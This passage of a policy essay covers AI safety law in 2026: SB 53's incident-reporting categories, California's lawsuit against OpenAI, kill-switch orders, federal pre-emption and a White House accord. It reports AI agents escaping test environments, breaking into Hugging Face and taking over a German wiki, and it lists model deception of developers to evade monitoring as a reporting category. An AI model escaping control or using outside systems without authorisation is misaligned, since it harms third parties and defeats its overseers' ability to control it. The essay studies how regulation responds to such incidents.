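SB 53 requires a report to the Office of Emergency Services after four kinds of critical safety incident:

- **Theft or tampering:** someone gains access to a model's parameters, with death or injury as a result.
- **Catastrophe:** a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- **Loss of control:** the developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
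- **Deception:** a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count during a test designed to provoke it.

The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. Only the last category plausibly fit, and it requires evidence that the model's deception made a catastrophe more likely. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the incident fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. The EU's Code of Practice requires a report on a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt, though this may not apply to a model in testing.

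California's law therefore covers much of the development process but sets a very high threshold for reporting what goes wrong during it. Near misses are often the best warning of a later catastrophe, and SB 53 does not require companies to report most of them. New York's shorter reporting deadline will not help much, because the amended RAISE Act defines an incident similarly.

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it by requiring developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. According to Constantin, OpenAI's proposed definition of a serious incident covers conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That would include the Hugging Face break-in but probably not the agents' takeover of the German wiki, since a public wiki has little confidential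 information to compromise. Lawmakers should choose a broader definition, such as any unauthorised use of an outside computer, because an agent that takes over someone else's website has plainly escaped and reporting it takes little work.

California responded in September with measures on outside review and emergency shutdown. Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks (Manteca Bulletin, *Newsom signs McNerney's bill to assess potential AI safety risks*). *Executive Order N-9-26* (California Governor's Office, 2026) says the state will certify the organisations that carry out these reviews and set standards for their independence.

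The same order, dated 18 September, revived the "kill switch" idea from the bill Newsom had vetoed (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). It also directed the state's Government Operations Agency to speed up the new oversight laws (MyNewsLA, *Newsom Expands AI Oversight, Advances 'Kill Switch'*, 2026). As recently as June, CSIS had found that shutdown duties had lost support and that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contained one. An executive order can prepare for such a duty, but the legislature would probably have to pass a law to impose it on private developers in general.

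### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, neither of which was written for AI. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a public nuisance is an interference with rights that a community shares, such as safe streets or clean water.

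One of the state's two main allegations is that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, without proper oversight. In its complaint, the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI removes safeguards from its models during experiments and had missed signs that agents were escaping. OpenAI learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face.

California also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how carefully it ran its tests. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

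OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. Its spokesman pointed to the technical reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Other companies' break-ins support the first point, but they would not excuse a misleading statement by OpenAI.

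The allegation about misleading statements is more conventional, because consumer law has long covered companies that exaggerate their products' safety. The outcome of the nuisance claim is harder to predict, because California has to persuade the court that careless testing threatens the public at large. The direct victims were fairly few organisations, and Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. California argues that a future escape could affect anything that depends on a computer or an internet connection.

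California does not have to show in its suit that OpenAI had placed the model on the market, because the Unfair Competition Law has no exemption for research before release. A dispute over this point hampers the European Commission. *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* (Lansing, 2026) quotes the state's argument that California's laws against harmful and deceptive conduct are not new, even if OpenAI's technology is.

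The suit partly fits Perault's view that existing law can deal with AI, but it applies that law to how a company develops its models, which Perault wanted to leave alone. It also shows the drawback of relying on existing law, since the state sued four months after the attack and complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted documents. A reporting duty that covered the break-in would have given officials much of the information they sought in July.

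The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The maximum total depends mostly on how the court counts violations. It would be $400,000 if the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, and $5 billion if it counted one violation for each of a million misled Californians.

California also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations and change its practices. A court order to change practices could be the most important result. For example, a judge might require OpenAI to keep certain tests off the internet and monitor them constantly. The court, with help from both sides' experts, would then be regulating how one company develops its models. Other developers would have good reason to copy the measures but would not be required to.

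### Federal pre-emption

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws, but it has not done so for frontier AI. In 2025 it considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and dropped it. That November, a bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general opposed a further attempt to pre-empt such laws through a defence spending bill (California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025)).

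In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 stayed in force. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would override burdensome state rules.

The federal government has since become more interested in frontier development. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. According to CSIS, the White House considered requiring a government review before the release of such models, but in June it chose a voluntary scheme in which companies can give officials early access.

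The most concrete plan for pre-emption is a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would override state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*. Nobody has formally introduced it in Congress. If it passed as drafted, it would probably suspend the central parts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. California's suit would be safer because it relies on unfair competition and nuisance laws, which apply to every business.

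There is a fair argument for a single national law, because a developer trains one model for the whole country and 50 different sets of training rules would cause a lot of duplicate work. But the laws passed so far in California, New York and Illinois are fairly similar, so a company that meets the strictest will have done most of the work for the others. Pre-emption would be reasonable if Congress replaced the state duties with federal ones at least as strong. Suspending the state duties before agreeing on a replacement would leave developers with fewer duties just as the incidents of 2026 have shown why some are needed.

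### The White House accord

For now, the federal government relies on voluntary commitments, which AI companies and President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The law firm Arnold & Porter describes the accord in *What's In A Name?* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

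The accord applies to companies, so it resembles entity-based regulation without the legal force. Its auditing commitments go further than SB 53, which only requires developers to disclose whether they used outsiders. But the accord is voluntary, so a company can leave when a competitor gets ahead, and the auditors have to start before the minimum standards exist. State law may still give the commitments some force. If a company tells customers that independent auditors check its safety work but limits what those auditors can see, a state could sue it for deception, much as California has sued OpenAI.
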